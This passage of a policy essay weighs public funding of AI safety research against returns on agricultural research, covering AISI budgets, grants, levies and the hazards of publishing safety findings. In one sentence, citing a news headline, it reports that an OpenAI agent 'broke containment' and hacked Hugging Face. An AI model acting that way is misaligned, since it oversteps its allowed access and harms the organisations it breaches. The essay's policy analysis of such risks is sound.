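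Kantor and Whalley conclude that this happened because distant farms caught up, not because the research lost its value. Advisers, cars and telephones made it easier for discoveries to reach those farms. The slow spread of results had considerably reduced the return on the early stations, which is a good argument for funding efforts to tell people about research as well as the research itself.

Discoveries cross national borders too. The CGIAR is a network of international research centres that works mainly on farming in poorer countries. Richer countries have also used its crops, and the review by Alston and colleagues cites studies of how wheat and rice varieties from centres in Mexico and the Philippines affected American farming. In 2020 Alston, Pardey and Rao also reported large returns on investment in the CGIAR. Few studies measure such spillovers. In an earlier survey by the group,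 fewer than a fifth of the evaluations allowed for any, between states or between countries.

### Forty per cent or ten

Most studies since Griliches have reported the internal rate of return (IRR), which he disliked. Hurley, Rao and Pardey collected 2,242 evaluations from 372 studies for *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research* (2014). The median IRR was 39 per cent a year. When they recalculated the returns as a modified internal rate of return (MIRR), which assumes that people reinvest the benefits at an ordinary market rate, the median fell to 9.8 per cent.

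An example shows how both can be right. Suppose a project costs 100 today and yields 40 a year for 30 years. Its IRR is 40 per cent. A bank account that paid 40 per cent would turn 100 into about 2.4 million in that time, whereas the project pays 1,200 in total. Even if its owner reinvests every payment at 5 per cent, the final sum is only about 2,660. The project's MIRR is 11.6 per cent, the annual growth needed to turn 100 into 2,660 over 30 years.

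The benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is another way to describe the project. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the 30 payments are worth 615 today, so the ratio is 6.1. If d is the discount rate and T is the number of years, the two measures are related by:

MIRR = (1 + d) × BCR^(1/T) − 1

The discount rate affects them in opposite directions:

| Discount rate, per cent | Benefit-cost ratio | MIRR, per cent a year |
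|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 22.8 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 40.0 |

The payments are the same in every row. A higher discount rate lowers the benefit-cost ratio because it makes distant benefits worth less. It also raises the MIRR, because the owner is assumed to reinvest each payment at that higher rate. The MIRR therefore means little without its discount rate. Rao and colleagues used a larger collection of studies and a discount rate of 10 per cent, and found a median MIRR of 16.4 per cent and a median benefit-cost ratio of 5.4. The rise in the median MIRR between the two papers does not show that research had become more profitable.

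Oehmke (2017) defended the IRR in a comment on the 2014 paper, arguing that a project's description already includes any decision to reinvest. Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2017) replied that the IRR is 2.5 to 5 times the MIRR across a wide range of assumptions. Oehmke has a point, since anyone can calculate the 40 per cent in the example without knowing what happens to the payments. The IRR is also higher than the cost of borrowing, which correctly indicates that this project is worth doing. But it misleads people who compare it with the interest on their savings. Rao and his colleagues have heard distinguished economists and government officials make this mistake in public talks.

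The IRR is also a poor guide to which research to fund. Hybrid corn and the project in the example have similar IRRs, but at a 10 per cent discount rate the benefits of hybrid corn were 150 times the costs, compared with 3.8 times in the example. Among 412 evaluations that reported both an IRR and a benefit-cost ratio, Rao and his colleagues found that the ranking by one explained only 26 per cent of the variation in the ranking by the other. Applying the same 10 per cent discount rate to every project raised this to 68 per cent, but a project's place in the two rankings still commonly differed by more than 100. Rice research has the highest median return of any crop by IRR, while maize research has the highest by benefit-cost ratio.

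With the measure corrected, agricultural research still looks like a good investment, but not an exceptional one. The state study's ratio of 32 to 1 corresponds to an IRR of only about 10 per cent after the team corrected a flaw in the usual calculation. An earlier summary of the same results had put the IRR at about 23 per cent. The benefits are large compared with the cost, but they take decades to arrive.

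### Other reasons for doubt

Economists may prefer to study successes, such as a project that produced a famous crop variety, and they rarely evaluate projects that produced nothing. The estimates in the survey by Alston and his colleagues ranged from a loss of 100 per cent to a return of 5,645 per cent a year, so they include some failures, but nobody knows how many others were never evaluated.

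This bias would have to be very large to make agricultural research a bad investment overall. At the median benefit-cost ratio of 5.4, the benefits from each dollar spent on a typical evaluated project would cover that dollar and more than four dollars of research that achieved nothing. The benefits of hybrid corn research could have covered about 149 failed projects of the same cost. The state study also largely avoids this bias, because it counts all the public money that states spent on research and extension, including the money they wasted.

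Dividing the credit between public and private research is harder. Companies don't have to publish their research spending in a form that economists can use. If private research grew alongside public research, a model that includes only public spending may overstate the returns to public research by including some of the benefits of private research. The private share of American agricultural research rose from 35 per cent in 1970 to 58 per cent in 2014, according to *The Case for AgARDA* (2023), a proposal for a new agricultural research agency from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If half the measured benefits came from private research, the ratio of 32 to 1 would fall to 16 to 1, which would still be a very good return.

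Taxes add another cost that most studies ignore. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.50, the ratio of 32 to 1 falls to about 21 to 1. But OTA pointed out that the usual measures also leave out the benefits of research on food safety and the environment, and of farm discoveries that other industries use. OTA judged that the true returns were probably high.

Many of the economists also work for institutions that receive agricultural research money. The CGIAR's own impact panel and Minnesota's experiment station supported the 2019 paper by Rao and his colleagues. These ties are a reason for caution, although this group has done more than most to lower the published estimates of returns.

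Returns might not stay as high as they have been. IFP reports that farm output per researcher has fallen by 3.7 per cent a year since 1970, a rate that would leave it at about 15 per cent of its starting level after 50 years. Growth in American farm output also slowed, from 2.45 per cent a year between the 1960s and the early 1980s to 0.69 per cent after 2000.

But output per researcher isn't a rate of return. A new discovery can be worth more than an old one even if it took more people to find, because it applies to a larger harvest. The group that compiled the returns looked for a decline in its own data and concluded that recent investments pay as well as earlier ones.

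IFP links the slower growth to cuts in public research funding, which has fallen by about a third over two decades. But if the effect of research peaks after 24 years, the slowdown since 2000 must largely have other causes. Most of the damage from the cuts would still be to come, and it is too early to know how large it will be.

### What carries over to AI safety

The spillover argument for public agricultural research also applies well to AI safety research, because any one funder gains only part of the total benefit. Agricultural research has produced measurable benefits for people who did not pay for it, and it shows that a government can make worthwhile discoveries without selling them.

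The percentage returns on agricultural research don't carry over to AI safety research. A finance ministry would be guessing if it expected a 10 per cent return because corn and wheat research had produced one. Returns on public money differ even among ordinary industries. In a study of 652 American manufacturers, Griliches found that privately financed research raised a company's productivity more than federally financed research did. But he measured the gain to the company itself, and public funding is supposed to benefit other people.

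The most obvious difficulty is that safety has no price or quantity to put into k × P × Q. Nobody can count the attacks that research prevented the way a farmer can count extra bushels. Jones's method puts a value on reducing the risk of death, which gives something like a price, but it can't be used to estimate k, the amount by which a given piece of research reduces the risk.

Governments nevertheless fund plenty of research whose output has no market price, including the food safety work that estimates of agricultural returns leave out. Heisey, King and Rubenstein, who studied this problem for the USDA, argue in *Public Research Yields High Returns... Measured in More Than Dollars* (2011) that economic reasoning can help evaluate such research even when nobody can quantify its benefits. The USDA Economic Research Service also notes that consumers and government agencies use new knowledge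 directly in their decisions. AI safety findings are often valuable in this way, because they can lead someone to delay a release or fix a safeguard.

Suppose a government spends £1 million testing a model, with a 1 in 50 chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause £500 million of harm, and a 50 per cent chance that the developer will then fix it. The expected benefit is £5 million, or five times the cost, which is close to the median ratio in agriculture. If the chance of finding the flaw is only 1 in 500, the expected benefit falls to £500,000, less than the test costs. An institute could at least measure some of the steps, such as whether developers fix the flaws it finds and how long its testers then need to break the same safeguard. These measurements would be useful before anyone knows how much harm the testing prevents, much as yields on a test plot are useful before anyone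 knows the size of the harvest.

Economists who cite the farm figures can easily overlook the problem of adoption. Farmers planted hybrid corn because it made them money, so the measured returns come from discoveries that people wanted to use. OTA warned that research on reducing pollution is different, because if a cleaner technique costs farmers money, the government may also have to change the incentives to get them to use it. A technique that makes a model safer but slower could go unused for the same reason, and the research would then return nothing. The best reply is that research can itself reduce the cost of safety, and AISI's experience suggests that developers will at least try to fix specific flaws when someone points them out.

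IFP describes a closer agricultural parallel to testing AI models. A farmer who detects a disease early may still have to kill the herd, while the neighbours benefit from the warning. Private companies therefore have little reason to develop better ways of detecting disease. Similarly, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model bears the cost of a delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The returns to crop breeding are a poor guide to the value of such warnings.

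AI safety findings may also go out of date much faster than findings from crop research. In the evaluations that Rao and his colleagues examined, benefits started about six years after the research began and lasted until about year 31. A finding about one model's safeguards may be obsolete within months, when the developer replaces the model. It would have to produce large benefits very quickly to match the return on the median farm project.

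Speed has advantages, however. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a pound of benefit next year is worth about nine times as much as a pound in 24 years' time, so a safety finding can justify its cost with much smaller benefits if they come soon. Some research will also outlast any particular model. A good method for detecting hidden abilities could be useful for many generations of them, just as breeding methods outlast individual varieties. A government would also learn sooner whether its spending was working. If Arrow was right that past returns are the best guide to future budgets, a government paying for AI safety could start adjusting its budget within a few years, while a state that founded an experiment station had to wait decades.

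Finally, the AI industry is concentrated. Public research made sense for farmers partly because they were too small to do it themselves, but Google DeepMind is large enough to do its own. OTA saw less need for public research to help the larger companies that supply farmers and process their crops, and it noted that the big, integrated companies in the chicken industry could keep many of the benefits of their research. AI labs are more like these chicken companies than like corn farmers, and government money in such industries may replace private money.

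This objection is strong against subsidising research that makes AI products better, but much weaker against subsidising research that protects the public, because even a large company has no financial reason to count the benefits to outsiders. Bloom and his colleagues found their gap between social and private returns among American companies, not farms. OTA also cites average returns on industrial research in the United States and Japan of 26 per cent to the industry that did the research and 85 per cent to the nation.

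Concentration also makes it easier to put results into practice. The early experiment stations had to reach millions of farmers, many of whom lived so far away that they didn't hear about a discovery for years. An institute that finds a better way to protect the most capable models needs to persuade only a handful of companies.

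## How public money reaches AI safety research

Governments fund AI safety research mainly by employing researchers, giving grants to universities and non-profits, providing free computing time, and funding agencies that run their own research programmes. The method largely determines who picks the questions, who owns the results and whether anyone has to publish them.

### Employing the researchers

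At AISI, ministers set the broad remit and the institute's leaders choose the projects. AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report and accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026).

The Crown owns the copyright in what civil servants write. Departments often let anyone reuse this work for free under the Open Government Licence, as DSIT did with its accounts. AISI has also released its testing software, Inspect, as open source. But a free licence only helps once a document is public, and the government decides which of its findings to release.

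Ministers can also reorganise an institute at any time. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026 and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurances that AISI would maintain its momentum.

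Civil service pay is a more permanent problem. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reported that many of its staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some of them called the job a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, used the same phrase when he told Congress how he hoped to recruit for the American centre.

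### Grants

Grants give outside researchers more say in what gets studied. A public body announces a theme, researchers propose projects, and the body picks among them. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, has £5 million for research on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. It gives up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so it can pay for at least 25 projects.

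A British university normally owns what its staff discover, unless the grant says otherwise. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, requires open access to the peer-reviewed articles it pays for. The rule doesn't require anyone to write an article, though most academics want to publish.

Ministers can influence an institution they don't run. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, receives public money but has its own trustees. In July 2025 the technology secretary wrote to their chair proposing that the institute shift its focus to national security, defence and "sovereign capability". Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces the government's reply to a question about whether the institute's other AI research would suffer.

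The Laboratory for AI Security Research combines government and university work, with partners including the intelligence agency GCHQ, AISI, Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. It started with £8.22 million of public money, which the government hoped would attract more from industry, as Sims reported in Security Matters.

### Free computing time

Some experiments need more computing power than a university can afford. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reported that academics with access to specialised AI chips typically had between one and eight, while industry researchers might have thousands. Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000.

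Britain has committed £1 billion to expanding its public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold. Its AI Security Institute says it has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. In the United States, a pilot called the National AI Research Resource offers shared computing to academics.

The body that allocates free computing time can reject a project, but researchers choose their own questions and usually keep their results. Free computing is particularly useful for interpretability research on open-weight models, but it doesn't give outsiders access to the internals of closed models.

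Companies can also donate computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's biosecurity laboratory £200 million of credits for using their models, so the laboratory will need their continued cooperation. If the companies value the credits at the prices they charge customers, the donation probably costs them much less than £200 million.

### Mission agencies

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to back risky research, gives individual programme directors unusual freedom to choose a problem and pay universities, companies and others to work on it. ARIA sets the terms for ownership and publication in its contracts. Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't use that law to ask for results it hasn't published.

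ARIA spent £152 million in 2025–26, and DSIT planned £1.2 billion for the following four years. Only part of this money goes to AI safety.

The same caution applies even more strongly to the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for using AI in scientific discovery. The administration requested $1.2 billion for it in fiscal 2027. The president of the University of Arizona, who chairs the programme's advisory subcommittee, argued for that money and more in *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The agent in the title came from OpenAI and had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Secure infrastructure might reduce such risks, but faster research into fusion or cancer is not AI safety research. Counting the whole programme as safety funding would make the American total look more than 100 times larger than the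 testing centre's budget.

Public funding for AI can grow even when total science funding is falling. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that overall U.S. federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

### How much governments spend

Press figures for AISI's funding are easy to misread. In May 2026, The New York Times put the institute's total backing at £360 million. In September, an opinion article in Mint said the institute got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million.

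The £240 million announced in 2025 was part of the £2 billion that the June 2025 Spending Review gave to the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's accounts place it in the research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. AISI's own figure of £66 million covers one financial year, so it is roughly a year's share of the £240 million rather than additional funding.

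The £360 million is harder to explain. It may include what the government had spent since 2023, but the newspaper gave no breakdown. On 24 October 2026, five months after the newspaper's article appeared, the government announced an extra £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Adding this to the £240 million also gives £360 million, but only by coincidence. The Treasury didn't say how many years the extra money would cover. If it covers the same four years as the £240 million, AISI will have about £90 million a year.

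The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI's £60 million to £66 million was worth about $80 million to $88 million in October. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding. That funding ratio is too low, perhaps because the article compared pounds with dollars.

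A bill in Congress would double the American centre's budget to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported him.

Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. The European Union's spending is harder to compare because its AI Office tests models partly to enforce the law, so its budget isn't a research budget.

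| Programme | Amount | What it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | DSIT, July 2026 |
| UK: AISI, increase | £120 million | Period not stated | HM Treasury, October 2026 |
| UK: Alignment Project | £27 million | About 60 projects; includes outside money | Computer Weekly, February 2026 |
| UK: Challenge Fund | £5 million | Up to £200,000 a project | Government Technology, March 2025 |
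| UK: Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million | First round of public money | Sims, 2024 |
| UK: ARIA | £1.2 billion | 2026–27 to 2029–30; all subjects | DSIT, July 2026 |
| UK: public AI computing | £1 billion | All AI research | DSIT, July 2026 |
| US: testing centre | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | FedScoop, July 2026 |
| Canada: AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years | Federal budget, April 2024 |

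Adding the rows could count some money twice, because AISI's grants may come out of its own budget, and ARIA and UKRI both contribute to the Alignment Project.

All of these sums are small beside what companies spend. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the American centre's annual budget in about seven hours and AISI's in less than three days. Most of a company's money goes on building, running and selling its models rather than on safety, but the gap suggests how easily companies can outbid governments for researchers and chips.

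### The Alignment Project

AISI runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million for some 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Researchers can also get computing power and mentoring from AISI's scientists.

The project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. UKRI and ARIA contribute British public money. Other backers include Australia's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and several philanthropic funders, such as Schmidt Sciences. The arrangement resembles the consortium of three labs described earlier, except that governments and charities also contribute money on behalf of people outside the industry.

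Outside money significantly increases the amount of research AISI can fund. If AISI provided the whole £27 million itself, it would spend about two-fifths of a year's budget and have to cut other work, such as testing. Each extra £1 million from a company pays for about two more projects. OpenAI benefits too, since it can learn from approaches its own staff might not have tried. Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

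The teams' independence depends partly on the terms of their grants. Computer Weekly's report on the February announcement covers the money, the backers and the support on offer, but not who would own the results or whether researchers would have to publish them. The most important question is whether a company that contributes can read a paper before publication and ask for changes or a delay. Ownership also matters, because a university that owned a new training method could license it to only one lab, even though the public had helped pay for it.

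Even with good terms, researchers might avoid annoying a company they hope will fund them again. This pressure is weaker than it would be with one sponsor, because the project has many backers and wouldn't necessarily end if one company left. It also helps that most alignment researchers are developing general methods, and a discovery about how to supervise AI agents needn't embarrass any particular company. I would be far more worried if OpenAI were helping to pay for a test of its own latest model.

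The conflict of interest is probably greater for AISI than for the researchers it funds. AISI looks for dangerous flaws in models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, but also wants those companies to keep contributing to its project. The project's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent academic who has long warned about AI risks, but also Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Kolter is a serious researcher on AI security, and excluding everyone with company ties would rule out many of the people best able to judge the proposals. However, he should stay out of any decision in which OpenAI has a particular interest.

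### Does public money replace company money?

If OpenAI would have paid for a project anyway, a public grant for it mainly saves OpenAI money. Economists call this crowding out.

The evidence from American agriculture is ambiguous about whether companies spend more on research because the government spends less. The private share of research spending had risen to more than half by 2014, while public funding fell in the later years. Even if public spending had fallen by a third since 1970, private spending would have had to grow by about 70 per cent to produce that shift. Companies may have been making up for the government's withdrawal, or they may have spent more because seeds and chemicals had become more profitable.

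Studies of government research in general are more reassuring. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), David, Hall and Toole reviewed 35 years of evidence and found that public funding displaced private research spending in about a third of the studies. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies increased their own research spending by about 5 per cent. They separated cause from effect by using changes in defence research budgets, which governments mostly make for military reasons.

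Defence is a special case because a company that does military research may hope to win a weapons contract, whereas AISI doesn't buy the models it tests. British officials nevertheless expect public money to attract private money in other fields. A minister's letter published by UK Parliament describes a research programme that "aims to crowd in" £1.5 billion of private spending with £500 million of public money. The £1.5 billion is a target, so it isn't evidence that public money attracts private spending.

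Some alignment research has commercial value, so public money is more likely to crowd out private spending in the Alignment Project than in tests of whether a model could help a terrorist. Glaese said that OpenAI's contribution "complements our internal alignment work". That may well be true, but outsiders can't see what the company would have spent otherwise.

Governments and companies also compete for the same people. Klyman and colleagues reported that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020. If AISI hires someone who would otherwise have joined Anthropic's safety team, public spending goes up but the amount of safety research may not. The public still gains something, because the researcher now works on questions that Anthropic might not have chosen and doesn't depend on Anthropic for a salary.

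### Making the companies pay

Even if public money doesn't replace company money, it may still subsidise some of the world's richest firms. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the British technology trade association techUK called the extra £120 million for AISI "a welcome win", having asked for more funding in its submission to the Treasury. This suggests that companies see some benefit in AISI, which they could reasonably pay for. It doesn't prove that AISI is a subsidy, since companies can want a competent testing body for good reasons.

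Australian farmers already pay for research in a similar way. Producers in an industry such as grain support a compulsory levy on what they sell, so no producer can leave the others to pay. The government collects the levy and passes it to a rural research and development corporation, which funds research for that industry. The government then matches the corporation's spending on eligible research, normally up to 0.5 per cent of the value of the industry's output. In an industry that sells A$10 billion of produce a year, a levy of 0.5 per cent raises A$50 million, and the matching money can bring the total to A$100 million.

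A small levy on AI developers would raise a substantial sum. If Anthropic had paid 0.1 per cent of its operating expenses last year, it would have contributed over $12 million, which is more than the American centre's whole budget. The other large developers would also pay, so none would be at much of a disadvantage to its rivals.

But the Australian system would need changes. Farmers are willing to pay partly because the research raises their own yields, and the corporations answer to them as well as to the government. AI companies that controlled a research fund would have a similar reason to favour work that improved their products, so the money would do more good if people outside the industry chose the research questions. And because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, compared with thousands of farmers, a single company might supply a large share of the fund and expect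 a large say in how it is spent.

The case for matching the levy with taxpayers' money is also weaker. The public gets much of the benefit, so the state could reasonably pay something, but the companies create the risk and can afford to pay for research on it. Matching would still be useful if the companies gave more than the law required.

The closest proposals for AI are Trout's fee on large training runs and Jones's tax on AI chips. Trout would give contributors a say in which research gets the money, while Jones would leave the choice to the government. Neither proposal has a long record in practice, as the farmers' scheme does.

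A compulsory levy would also protect an institute's independence better than the voluntary contributions that partly fund the Alignment Project. A company that dislikes what an institute publishes can stop donating, but it would still owe the levy.

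## When free publication reduces risk and when it adds to it

The case for funding safety research does not settle who should see the results. A government could fund a project because no company would, then share the findings only with the labs that can act on them. The argument for free publication concerns research that has already been paid for, and it applies equally whether a government or a company paid.

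### Why a finding should be free

Passing on a finding costs almost nothing, as Arrow noted, so charging for it keeps people out without saving anything. Suppose an institute develops a method for detecting a dangerous flaw in AI models that is worth £300,000 to one large developer and £20,000 to each of ten small ones. To recover as much of its spending as possible, the institute would charge £300,000 and make one sale, because eleven sales at £20,000 would raise only £220,000. The small developers would go without, and society would lose £200,000 of benefit. If the institute kept the method secret, society would lose all £500,000.

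The small developers also need the help most. Google DeepMind could probably develop a similar method itself, but a startup with 20 employees probably couldn't.

Publication also lets outsiders check the work, which rarely happens in this field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie assessed the papers alone, and with a sample of only ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent. That would still be low for research that people may rely on when they decide whether a model is safe.

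Legislators also need the evidence to decide whether to regulate AI. If an institute reports a flaw privately to a developer, the developer may fix it, but legislators learn nothing. Members of Congress have been in roughly this position since the American centre stopped publishing reports on particular systems.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists similar benefits of openness, including lower costs, review by a wider community and outside oversight. But it concludes that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, mainly because anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards or train it to do new things. A report about a model doesn't let readers do this, so the objection is much weaker against publishing findings, although publishing either is irreversible.

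### Inspect, a shared tool

AISI's testing software, Inspect, is a good example of how sharing saves work. A researcher writes a test once, and Inspect can run it on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, score the answers and keep a detailed log. AISI released it in spring 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect* lists the software under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it for free. According to AISI, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026, and a companion project offered over 200 ready-made tests.

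The best evidence of Inspect's value comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models and had already used its own software for tens of thousands of test runs. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why it decided to switch after a three-month trial. Apollo expected Inspect to provide features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure environments for testing AI agents. It had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests into the formats its partners used. It expected some drawbacks too, including less control over the design and possibly weeks of work to move its old tests across.

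METR, another organisation that tests AI models, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes also use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. It says Inspect could significantly lower costs for new testing companies. Nobody seems to have measured the total saving, but if Apollo saved even a few months of engineering work, a dozen similar organisations would together have saved several years.

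Free software still costs money to maintain. Apollo praised Inspect's developers for answering complex questions within minutes or hours, and someone has to pay those developers. Sharing a tool also adds risk, because one bug could distort many organisations' results at once, although more people are looking for bugs.

Inspect is an easy case for publication because the framework itself contains little that would help an attacker. Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder.

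### Information that helps attackers

An information hazard is true information whose spread can help someone cause harm. Physicists published major results on nuclear fission in open journals until around 1940, when American scientists began to conceal theirs as a bomb began to look achievable. In AI safety, the obvious example is a detailed account of how a safeguard failed, which the developer needs in order to repair the safeguard. A test of whether a chatbot can help make a biological weapon may be hazardous even if the chatbot fails it, because the testers need an answer key to mark the chatbot's answers.

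The harm from publishing a weakness depends on how fast each side can use the information. Suppose attackers need one week to exploit a published weakness and the developer needs 13 weeks to fix it. Immediate publication leaves people exposed for 12 weeks. But if attackers would have found and exploited the weakness on their own after four weeks, people would have been exposed for nine weeks anyway, so publication adds only three. Seger and colleagues argue that openness has usually favoured defenders in ordinary software. They expect advanced AI to be different because flaws take a lot of work to find and fixes are often complicated and hard to apply.

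Publishing safety research can also spread capabilities. A training method that stops an AI agent from cheating on programming tasks makes it better at programming, and therefore more useful to a criminal who wants to write malicious software. Blomquist and colleagues described this as the safety-capability paradox, and free publication makes it worse by giving the method to every developer, including careless ones. However, if the method is commercially valuable, companies would probably have found it soon anyway. Publication then brings the gain in capabilities forward by a few months, which usually adds only a small risk.

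### When safer technology makes developers bolder

A safety finding can increase risk even if no attacker reads it and it does nothing for capabilities. Suppose the risk of an accident is:

risk = k × v

Here v is the developer's speed and k is the risk at a speed of 1. If k is 2 per cent and v is 1, the risk is 2 per cent. If a published finding then halves k to 1 per cent and the developer keeps to the same speed, the risk falls to 1 per cent. If the developer instead doubles its speed, the risk is 2 per cent again, and if it triples its speed, the risk rises to 3 per cent.

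It may seem odd that a developer would speed up that much, but it can be the profitable choice. Suppose each doubling of speed adds the same amount to profits, so that they grow with a × ln(v), where a is a constant, and an accident costs the developer H. The developer then maximises:

a × ln(v) − H × k × v

The developer's best speed is a/(Hk). Halving k therefore doubles the speed, and the risk stays at a/H however much safety researchers discover. If profits grow faster with speed, for example as 2a√v, the best speed is (a/(Hk))². Halving k then quadruples the speed, which doubles the risk. But if a developer is already moving as fast as its chips and staff allow, it can't speed up, so halving k halves the risk to the public.

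*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies this effect, called risk compensation, in a race between two rival states. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Waiting has an advantage because a state that fully masters the technology can deploy it with no risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states.

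In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back, taking no risk unless the laggard catches up and then using the weaker version, which has a 5 per cent risk. If that chance is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can.

Suppose a published finding cuts that risk from 22 to 16 per cent. With the example's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to 17 per cent. Further research would then reduce the chance of disaster, because both states would already be deploying at full power. But even cutting the risk to just above 5 per cent, the lowest the example allows, would leave the chance of disaster above its original level.

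The 4 per cent figure is based on the assumption that the states settle on the safest course that is stable for both. If they were already being reckless, the same finding would have made them safer. Safety findings are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals deploy dangerous technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues got similar results with more than two racers, and when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. They conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making less powerful versions of the technology safer so that states choose those.

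Their model is about governments, but it could also apply to a company that is holding back an AI model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A partial fix might have persuaded Anthropic to release Mythos, leaving people in more danger than if there had been no fix. If a company is going to release its model regardless, the same partial fix is an improvement. An institute often won't know which situation it is in. This is a reason to be careful about publishing partial fixes for models that developers are withholding, but not a general reason to keep safety research secret.

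Sharing knowledge can also prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that had already published all its discoveries would have nothing to offer.

### When scores reveal who is ahead

Institutes also publish information about how capable models are, which can affect a race differently. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities. Two states have capabilities x₁ and x₂, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance p is its capability minus its safety. The chance that the first state wins is:

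e^(m × p₁) / (e^(m × p₁) + e^(m × p₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 2, and 88 per cent if m is 20. The winner deploys the technology, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

If each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states that neglect safety because they assume they are behind. If capabilities are public, a state that is far behind has little reason to do this, but two states that learn they are close in capability may both sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and losing is almost as bad as a disaster, a leader with an advantage of 0.9 takes no risk, while one with an advantage of 0.09 accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster. In the main simulation,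 public information was more dangerous than private information only when m was above about 6.

In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented this missile race. But the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, made Soviet progress public and started a race to catch up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

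In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If developers believe a small lead will decide the race, news like this could encourage them to cut corners. But they already compare their models on public tests, so an institute's score probably changes their beliefs only a little. The score is more useful to a legislator or a bank's security team, who can't easily run the tests themselves.

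### How much of a finding to publish

Much of the danger lies in particular details, which an institute can withhold while publishing the rest. Navaie proposes a ladder of four levels for this:

- **Level 0, public:** researchers release the code, data, testing methods and overall results, as far as the law allows.
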